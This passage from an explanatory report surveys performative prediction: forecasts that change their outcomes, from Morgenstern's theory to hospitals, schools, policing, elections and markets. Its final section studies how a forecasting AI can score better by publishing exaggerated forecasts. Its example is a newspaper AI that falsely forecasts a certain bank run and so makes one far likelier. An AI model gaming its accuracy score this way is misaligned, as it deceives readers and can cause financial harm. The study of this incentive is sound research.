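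The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was faster still. On 8 March the bank, which served many technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

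Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tried to measure Twitter's contribution to the run. Banks that Twitter users had discussed more beforehand lost more of their stock-market value during it, even after the researchers accounted for the banks' bond losses and uninsured deposits. These weaknesses also did more damage at banks that got more attention on Twitter. Hour by hour, a bank's share price tended to fall after heavier discussion of it. This timing makes it less likely that people were only tweeting about earlier losses, but the tweets and the price falls could still have been reactions to the same news. The study also measured share prices rather than withdrawals.

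Payment records suggest that factors other than social media contributed to the runs. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used transfers between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs that month. Large institutional depositors, rather than small savers, appear to have driven these runs. Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not, and publicly traded banks were disproportionately likely to have one. This fits the idea that visible bad news helps depositors act at the same time, whether it reaches them through Twitter, a falling share price or a phone call from an investor. Neither study separates the effect of Twitter's ranking of posts from that of messages depositors sent each other directly, so the recommender's contribution to the run is unknown.

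## The theory of forecasts that change their own outcome

Reflexivity is the influence that beliefs and forecasts have on the social system they are about. For example, a public prediction of the run on Silicon Valley Bank a day early might have helped to start it. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reflexivity makes economic forecasting impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so make the forecast wrong.

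Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on without end.

Forecasts can also cause what they predict. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a solvent bank that becomes insolvent because enough depositors believe a rumour that it already is. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists saw Black workers as strikebreakers and so excluded them from unions, which left many with little choice but to break strikes.

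### The replies of 1954

In 1954 two papers used the same mathematics to answer Morgenstern. The economist Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) is about prices, and distinguishes a private prediction, which has no effect because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a public one, which people can react to.

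Suppose that both the forecast and the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and write R(p) for the outcome when the forecaster publishes p. A forecast is self-confirming if it comes out right once people have reacted to it:

R(p) = p

A forecast that comes true after it is published is a fixed point of R, the function that gives the outcome for each published forecast. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher. If R is continuous (has no sudden jumps), the gap between outcome and forecast can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so at least one forecast must come true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to several quantities at once. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private, unpublished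 prediction right.

Votes come in whole numbers, so an electorate's reaction to a forecast can't be strictly continuous. If a small change in the forecast sways one voter at a time, some forecast will still be within one vote of the result, but if many people change their minds at the same threshold, every forecast could miss by many votes.

A bigger problem is that forecasters may be unable to find a self-confirming forecast even when one exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know in full how people will react to the forecast, including how much they believe it. Each level of belief has its own self-confirming forecast. The paper also describes a 1964 extension to farm prices, in which the price settled if the public forecast was exactly right but never settled if the forecast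 was slightly off.

The result also does not carry over automatically to a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy with many markets and uncertainty about the future. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized how economists predicted the effects of new policies. They relied on relationships estimated from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that people make decisions differently under a new policy, so the old relationship may no longer hold. A model can therefore forecast well in the short term and still give no useful guidance about a change of policy.

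The investor George Soros used reflexivity to argue that social science can't work like physics. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) says that people try both to understand the world and to change it, and that these aims interfere with each other. Saying "I love you" may change the feelings of both the speaker and the listener, whereas nobody's beliefs affect whether it is raining. Soros considers reflexivity only one source of uncertainty and puts more weight on people's limited understanding. His argument is purely verbal, so it doesn't show how much harder reflexivity makes any particular forecast.

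### Correcting a forecast step by step

Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast p of how full a bridge will be, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Drivers avoid the bridge when they expect it to be busy, so it turns out to be 0.9 − 0.6p full. The forecast is self-confirming when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5625.

The service can find this number without knowing the formula by using each day's result as the next day's forecast. If it starts by forecasting 0.2, the bridge is 0.78 full. The next day it forecasts 0.78, and the bridge is 0.432 full. Each correction overshoots, but the forecast's distance from 0.5625 shrinks by 40% every time. After ten corrections, the forecast is within about 0.002 of the right value. The forecasts approach the same value from any other starting point.

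Now suppose drivers react more strongly and the bridge is 1.1 − 1.2p full, though never less than 0 or more than 1. The self-confirming forecast is 0.5, but each correction now moves the forecast to the other side of 0.5 and increases its distance from it by 20%, until it reaches a limit. If the service starts at 0.45, the thirteenth correction reaches 1, and the forecasts then alternate between 0 and 1.

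In a third case, the service forecasts the probability of a traffic jam. If the forecast is below 0.5, drivers take the bridge and cause a jam. Otherwise, they all stay away. For any forecast below 0.5, the correct probability is therefore 1, and for any other forecast it is 0, so no single forecast is right. The 1954 argument does not apply because the drivers' reaction jumps at 0.5.

When people follow the crowd, there may be several self-confirming forecasts. Suppose a forecast says that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, and publishing it leads a share 3p² − 2p³ to do so. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all come true. If the forecaster repeatedly replaces the forecast with the share that it would produce, any starting forecast below 0.5 moves towards 0, and any above 0.5 moves towards 1, a full run.

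| Outcome when the forecast is p | First forecast | Next five forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.20 | 0.78, 0.43, 0.64, 0.52, 0.59 |
| 1.1 − 1.2p | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.59, 0.40, 0.62 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 3p² − 2p³ | 0.40 | 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 |

The problem in the second row is the way the service corrects its forecasts, although it looks like what Morgenstern feared. If the service moved only halfway from its last forecast to the last outcome, the distance from 0.5 would shrink by 90% a day. It could also draw a straight line through two days of data and calculate the right forecast directly. In the third row there is no right forecast, so no method of correction can find one.

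Palacio-Vera's own model includes both people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like the drivers, and people who do the same, like the depositors. If there are enough of the first kind, a forecaster who can predict the outcome correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how widely people believe the forecast. If everyone follows the crowd, a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible, so the difficulty is getting people to believe the forecast.

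### Models that change their own data

Morgenstern and his critics considered a single forecast about the whole economy. A machine-learning model makes separate forecasts about thousands of people, and developers normally assume that these forecasts don't affect the data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when they do.

They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when an institution uses the model. The rule that links the two is the distribution map. A loss function measures how wrong the model is about one case, for example by the squared error. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

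performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, with each model tested on the data that its own use would produce. Someone who has only the current data can check whether a model is stable, but usually not whether it is optimal, because the data don't show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

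Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas apply to a lender. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and 70% of one and 30% of the other would default if it treated everyone alike. The lender forecasts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the riskier group and 0.5 − θ for the safer one. It charges the riskier group more, which raises that group's default rate by 0.2θ, and charges the safer group less, which lowers its default rate by the same amount.

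| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Actual default rate | Brier score | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.22 |
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 | 0.27 |

If the lender had kept its forecasts secret and charged everybody the same, the best possible Brier score would have been 0.21 and predictability 0.16, so acting on the forecasts makes defaults easier to predict in this example. The optimal model also scores better than the stable one even though it is badly calibrated. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which drives them further apart and improves accuracy by more than the exaggeration reduces it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this part of the gain "steering", as opposed to learning about people as they are. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy therefore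 does not guarantee self-confirming forecasts, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* also argues.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. In the example, a lender that starts with the old data and keeps retraining would use θ = 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, so it quickly approaches the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges on a single stable model if

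ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. The size of a shift is its earth mover's distance, the least amount of moving needed to turn one set of data into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ means the best model stands out clearly. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ.

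For the bridge forecasts, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition requires ε to be less than 1. The first reaction meets it with an ε of 0.6, but the second has an ε of 1.2 and does not. If the lender uses a linear loss instead of a bowl-shaped one, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly people react. Perdomo and colleagues give such a counterexample for each of their assumptions, so none can simply be dropped.

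When the loss is bowl-shaped and does not change too quickly with the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to ε, so the two nearly coincide if people hardly react. When people react more strongly, stable models can be far from optimal, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises. The paper identifies conditions under which a developer can minimise performative risk directly instead of retraining towards stability.

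These mathematical results include little about how people really behave. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records of real borrowers, but they simulated the borrowers' reactions. They assumed that applicants alter their details to look safer, and that larger changes are harder to make. The test shows how retraining performs when applicants behave this way, but not how common such applicants are.

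### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The convergence theorem does not cover reactions that jump, as in the traffic-jam example. Institutions often react this way. A school may give extra help to every student whose forecast falls below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets that help.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that calibrated forecasts are possible even then. This holds however people react, provided that the outcome stays within known limits and the forecasts don't change the information they are based on. The forecaster must be willing to choose each forecast partly at random, and people see and react to the number that is drawn.

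Perdomo's definition of calibration uses a set of tests. Each test gives a weight c to every case, which may depend on the person's characteristics and on the forecast. The forecasts pass if the weighted errors average out to almost zero:

average of c × (outcome − forecast) ≈ 0, for every test in the set

If the only test weights every case equally, the forecasts only have to be right on average. Further tests can require them to be right on average for older patients, for example, or among forecasts close to 30%.

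The method uses algorithms for a seemingly harder game in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One of these algorithms tracks its past errors. If forecasts near 0.4 have been too low and forecasts near 0.6 too high, it picks a number in between at which the errors balance. The forecaster runs the algorithm on n real cases and saves the forecasting rule it used for each. For every later case, the forecaster picks a saved rule at random and publishes its forecast. The guarantee holds however people react, because they can't do more damage than an opponent who is trying to make the forecasts fail. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary machine learning, and the computation is manageable.

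This answers the question that the 1954 papers left open, which was how to find the right forecasts. However, Perdomo also shows with a simple example that such forecasts can be worthless. An event either happens or not, and its probability depends only on the published forecast p:

probability = p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less

probability = p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5

No fixed forecast is exactly right, because the probability always differs from the forecast by 0.01. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.501. The event has probability 0.51 after a forecast of 0.5, and 0.491 after a forecast of 0.501. The average forecast and the overall probability are both 0.5005. The two errors are equal and opposite, so they almost cancel in any test that gives nearly the same weight to nearly equal forecasts. The forecaster can make the remaining error as small as they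 like by choosing a second number closer to 0.5.

| What the forecaster publishes | How often the event happens | Mean squared error | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1% | 0.01 | About 0 |
| 0.5 or 0.501, at random | 50% | 0.25 | About 0 |
| Always 1 | 99% | 0.01 | About 0 |

The random forecasts are calibrated and stable, but they do no better than a coin toss, and their error is about as large as any forecasting rule's can be for this event. Always publishing 0, or always publishing 1, makes the error 25 times smaller. Perdomo concludes that calibration is not enough and that good forecasters must also consider how they shape the outcome.

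As the last column shows, always publishing 0 makes the event so rare that there is almost nothing left to predict, but it doesn't help anyone tell which events will happen. If the event is a bank failure, always publishing 1 would be just as accurate, but it would ruin nearly every bank.

In the traffic-jam example, a forecaster who publishes 0.499 and 0.5 equally often would also be calibrated to within rounding, with a jam on half the days. The exact number published determines whether there will be a jam. Even in this extreme case, the event remains predictable, although the public forecast fails. An observer who knows how drivers react could wait for the forecast and then predict the outcome perfectly, as long as they kept their prediction private.

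### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems assume that the same model always produces the same reaction. Real reactions change as people learn to trust a forecaster or to game a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, notes that the data may also change for unrelated reasons, such as the ageing of the population a hospital serves. A forecaster who sees only the latest data may be unable to tell the two kinds of change apart. If the reaction shifts faster than the forecaster can correct for it, the self-confirming forecast changes before anyone reaches it.

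The basic theory also covers only one forecaster. Suppose two traffic services each publish a forecast for the bridge and drivers react to the average, so that the bridge's fullness is 0.9 − 0.6 × the average forecast. If one service always publishes 0.3, the other can be right only by publishing about 0.623, so its best forecast depends on its rival's error. Perdomo mentions a proof that competing models converge in one setting, but there is no general result for a market where dozens of companies retrain their models on data that all of them have influenced.

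The theory also does not cover one-off events, because calibration describes a long series of forecasts. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula guarantees an average error below 0.05 only after about 61,000 cases. This is a worst-case figure, and the method may do much better in practice. A hospital network could collect that many cases, but the United States holds only 25 presidential elections in a century. Publishing a randomly chosen forecast would also be hard to defend to a patient or a voter.

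Finally, accuracy is not always the forecaster's goal. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return so that staff can prevent those returns. If the staff succeed, the forecasts look wrong. A self-confirming forecast would account for the benefit of the extra care and be more accurate, but it might label fewer patients as high-risk, so some might miss out on that care.

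Despite these gaps, Morgenstern's general claim is mistaken. Reflexivity does not by itself make forecasting impossible, and in the lender's case it makes outcomes easier to predict. It seriously impairs forecasting when people react strongly, all at the same threshold, or in ways that keep changing. Finding out how often that happens requires studying real forecasts and the people who use them, not mathematics alone.

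## Forecasts that changed outcomes in practice

AI forecasts have prevented deaths in at least one hospital trial, but dropout warnings in American schools have had no clear effect. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a forecast changed the outcome. A prediction that a patient will die can come true because the patient was beyond help or because doctors stopped treatment in response to it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know what happened to similar patients whose doctors had no forecast.

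### Medical forecasts

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer and wants to spare those who would gain little from it. It trains a model to predict who will survive for six months, then treats only the patients with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner, also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited. This is the main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023).

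The table adds invented survival rates for two groups of equal size. Throughout, the model forecasts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. AUC here is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only patients with forecasts above 50% |
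|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Predictability | 0.04 | 0.08 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new policy, yet the model's scores improve. Only a calibration check would reveal the change, because 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive instead of the predicted 40%. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is helping patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either no patient's treatment changed or the change made no difference to survival. When doctors instead use the model to give high-risk patients an effective treatment, its AUC may fall because more of those patients survive.

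The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The study used simulations and no patient data, so it shows that such harm could occur under ordinary conditions, not that it has.

In the best-measured case, by contrast, forecasts of death led to fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. Software analysed electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true relative reduction in the death rate could be anywhere from 1%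 to 30%. Among patients with high-risk recordings, the death rate was 31% lower in the alert group, where they received more intensive care.

These forecasts helped prevent some of the outcomes they predicted, as the hospitals hoped. If the model was well calibrated for patients without alerts, it would overstate the danger to high-risk patients with alerts by roughly 45% (1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45). A hospital that judged the model only on accuracy might stop using it.

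An alert can also fail to change outcomes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of software that looks for hearts that pump weakly. Doctors ordered ultrasound scans of the heart for 17.1% of patients in the alert group and 17.3% in the control group, and death rates did not differ significantly either. These were secondary results, but they fit the explanation that alerts don't reduce deaths unless they change patients' care.

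*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two studies of sepsis alerts, neither randomised, that found 17–19% lower mortality. One compared patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose teams took longer. The quicker teams may also have had more staff, and they may have responded fastest to patients who were obviously ill, so the alert may not explain the whole difference in mortality.

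The strongest real-world evidence for self-fulfilling prognoses concerns doctors' judgement, not AI. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors often withdraw life support from those they expect never to recover. Once they do, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong, as *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one centre, most of which followed the withdrawal of life support. Three or four experts reviewed each case. In 64% of cases, at least one of them thought the patient would have had a 1% or better chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. All of them thought so in only 16%.

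A 1% chance of recovery is a low threshold, and only 14% of cases had at least one expert who put the chance at 10% or more. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The number of patients who would have recovered is therefore probably small, but it is impossible to measure. An AI model trained on these records would treat every death as evidence that such patients can't recover.

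### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department has used a model since 2012 to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. School staff can look up the results and decide whom to help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labeled high-risk.

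To test whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and below the cut-offs that divide a continuous score into risk categories. These students are almost identical apart from their label, so a sudden jump in graduation rates at a cut-off is probably due to the label. The researchers estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The warnings may have helped some students graduate, making the forecasts slightly less accurate, or they may have had no effect. The method measures the effect only for students near a cut-off, who may gain more or less than those at greatest risk.

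This may be partly because schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into useful help. Around two thirds of schools logged on regularly, and the available data showed no sign that heavier use led to better results. An earlier randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools similarly found that warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions.

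The forecasts may also have added little to what schools already knew. Facts about a student's school and district predicted dropout nearly as well as the full model, and five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Perdomo and colleagues argue that directing help to whole schools would have worked at least as well. If so, Wisconsin could predict dropout well for years without preventing much of it, because identifying at-risk students did not change the conditions that put them at risk.

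### Police patrols and crime records

A crime forecast can seem to come true even if it has no effect on crime. Police record some offences only because officers are there to see them, so a forecast that sends officers to a neighbourhood adds to that neighbourhood's crime records, which the next forecast uses.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a model with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, with a probability equal to its share of all crimes recorded so far, and records any crime discovered there. If both areas have the same crime rate, how the officer's time is split between them in the long run depends on chance and on the initial records. If a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the officer ends up going only to B.

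Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which are recorded wherever the officer is. The formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the long-run share of patrols for different mixtures of reported crimes and crimes found on patrol. Area B has 52% of the crime in every row.

| Weight on crimes that patrols discover | Share of patrols sent to area B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 62% |
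| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

The feedback loop persists to some degree whenever crimes discovered by patrols are included in the data, but it becomes a runaway loop only when they supply nearly all of it. The danger is therefore serious for forecasts of drug offences, which victims rarely report, and much smaller for burglary. This calculation assumes that residents of all areas are equally likely to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found feedback loops in simulations with data from Baltimore, both for a predictive system and for simpler maps of past crime. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster.

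In a field experiment in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2013, police in three districts received daily maps marking 20 small areas to patrol. Each map came from either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports that, with an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the difference between them was too uncertain to show that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime programmes, mistakenly presents the 7.4% as the algorithm's advantage over the analysts.

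Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two districts and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, whereas they should have risen if officers had just been making more arrests wherever the map sent them. So the experiment provides no sign of a runaway loop, and some evidence that the forecasts reduced the crimes they predicted. It lasted less than eight months in each district, which may be too short for a loop to build up, and the data exclude searches and stops without an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software.

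### Traffic and elections

Like the bridge forecasts described earlier, a navigation app's forecast of a clear road can turn out wrong because drivers act on it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note. The risk grows with the number of drivers who follow the app. If 4,000 cars an hour use a motorway and 1% of drivers follow an app onto a side street, the street gets 40 extra cars an hour. If 20% follow it, the street gets 800 and probably jams.

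In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. The closures are good evidence that apps move congestion, but they do not show how much worse the apps' travel-time forecasts became. An app that tracks its users' speed can detect a new jam within minutes and correct its forecast, so the diversions may do more harm to drivers than to forecast accuracy.

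Election forecasts can affect whether people vote as well as whom they vote for. Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared turnout before and after a reform ended this. It estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

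But an exit poll is almost a final result, and ordinary polls seem to matter less. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed American voters different polls before elections for governor. Voters who saw a close poll came to expect a closer race but were no more likely to vote. Even a large fall in turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more than the other, so these studies do not show that forecasts have decided elections.

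### The Citrini scenario and share prices

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In their scenario, AI has replaced so many office workers that US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%, according to Fortune (2026). The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction". As the essay spread, shares in several companies it named fell by 4–6%, and many people blamed the essay for the fall.

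The US announced new tariffs at about the same time, which could also have lowered these share prices. If, for example, tariff news lowered the whole market by 1% and these shares usually move 1.3 times as much as the market, tariffs would explain 1.3 percentage points of a 5% fall. Tariffs apply to imported goods, so they should do less direct damage to a software company than to a retailer, although both would suffer if the economy slowed.

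That leaves much that the essay could explain, but investors were already worried about AI's effect on software companies. The list of falling shares is also selective, because people looking for the essay's effects would naturally pick out the named companies that fell most. A fair test would match every company in the essay with a similar one it left out and compare their prices hour by hour after publication. Without such a test, the most reasonable conclusion is that the essay contributed to the falls in some of these shares. The evidence doesn't show that it caused the full 4–6% or a fall in the wider market.

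The essay contained little new information about any company, so if it did move prices, it probably did so by giving many investors the same story at the same moment. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Falling share prices would fulfill the essay's main claim, that unemployment will rise, only if they lasted long enough to make companies cut jobs. Nobody can check the scenario until 2028.

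News reports continue to link Citrini's publications to market moves. On 4 November 2026, Citrini (2026), in *State of the Themes*, announced "The End of the Trade (as we know it)" and a complete overhaul of its share index. The next day, MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026) linked the report to moves in Asian technology shares. The moves matched the report in timing and direction, but this is weak evidence that the report caused them, because markets move every day.

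A statement can also move prices because the speaker has power over the outcome. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 147 points on 14 September 2026 after heads of AI companies called for slower development. Investors who sold may have been responding to what these executives planned to do rather than to a forecast.

### Bettors who try to change the result

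Prediction markets give people a direct financial reason to change the outcomes they are forecasting. Their contracts pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Someone who holds 100,000 contracts gains $10,000 on average by raising the chance of the event by ten percentage points. Few people can shift a national election by that much, but one person can easily decide a small event.

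In October 2025, people bet on which words would come up during an investor call held by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At the end of the call, the company's head, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the bets and read out several of the words. Every bet on those words paid out, regardless of the odds a minute earlier. Armstrong seems to have meant it as a joke, but it shows that a forecast is unreliable when its subject can read it and has time to respond.

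Bettors can also try to change the record of an event that is already over. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, received death threats over his report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. The threats came from people who had bet on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and wanted the article to say that Israel had intercepted the missile so that they would win. Fabian refused to change it, but a less experienced reporter might have given in. The market would then have paid out on a false account, and forecasters who use market results to measure their accuracy would have relied on a wrong answer.

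Insider trading makes a prediction market's forecast more accurate by bringing true information into the price, though the people on the other side of the bets lose money. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian over bets on military operations they allegedly made using classified information. Such bets could affect the outcome if an enemy noticed the odds jump and prepared for an attack. An insider who can influence the date of an operation also has a reason to choose the date that pays best.

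These cases show that bettors have real incentives to change outcomes, but not how often they succeed. Successful attempts may be the hardest to find, since someone who quietly changes a minor event has no reason to mention it.

### What makes a forecast change its subject

A simple calculation helps explain why some of these forecasts mattered and others did not:

change in outcome = share of decision-makers reached × share who trust the forecast × share of those who act × effect of acting

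An accurate forecast has little effect if any one step between the forecast and the outcome mostly fails. Suppose an alert reaches 90% of doctors, 80% of them trust it, half of those change the treatment, and the change cuts a patient's risk of death by 20%. Deaths fall by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 20%, or about 7%. If only 5% of the doctors who trust the alert change the treatment, deaths fall by about 0.7%, which even a large trial would probably miss.

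Most schools in Wisconsin looked at the warnings, and the scores were accurate enough to deserve trust. The problem was probably that schools had limited ability to act on them. A school can't easily undo years of disadvantage, whereas a doctor can move a patient to intensive care within hours. In the earlier trial with jobseekers, caseworkers didn't trust the recommendations and largely ignored them.

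How early a forecast arrives affects what people can still do about it. A warning of a heart problem is useless if it arrives after the patient has collapsed. Mainland exit polls reached France's overseas voters too late for them to change the national result, but they could still decide not to vote. More time does not always make a forecast's effect larger, because it also lets critics respond and people forget. Readers of the Citrini scenario had more than two years to act, and hardly any of them could influence national unemployment, but they could sell shares within seconds.

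In markets and on roads, people also react to each other, so the formula gives only the first round of the effect. If each fall in a share price leads to further selling, the total effect can be several times larger. On roads the total effect is smaller than the first round, because each driver who leaves a crowded road makes it more attractive to the rest.

Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on what people do with it, not on any of these conditions. A prediction that a patient will die may prevent the death if doctors respond by giving more care, or contribute to it if they decide the patient is not worth treating.

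## Systems that gain accuracy by making people more predictable

A forecaster can become more accurate by understanding people better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose a system publishes the probability of an event, and people would react so that the event happens 50% of the time if the system publishes 0.5 and 95% of the time if it publishes 0.95. When an event happens with the published probability p, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p × (1 − p). That is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95. A system that picks the forecast with the better score will publish 0.95, whether the event is a street party or a riot. The better score reflects no extra knowledge, because anyone who knew how often the event happens would score just as well.

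### Why exaggeration can pay

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. That guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it can. In their main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

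p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three honest forecasts are available, but the false forecast that a run is certain scores best. Publishing it makes a run more than nine times as likely as publishing a forecast of 10% would.

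Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is completely certain. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, their analysis implies that

forecast − true probability = s × (forecast − 0.5)

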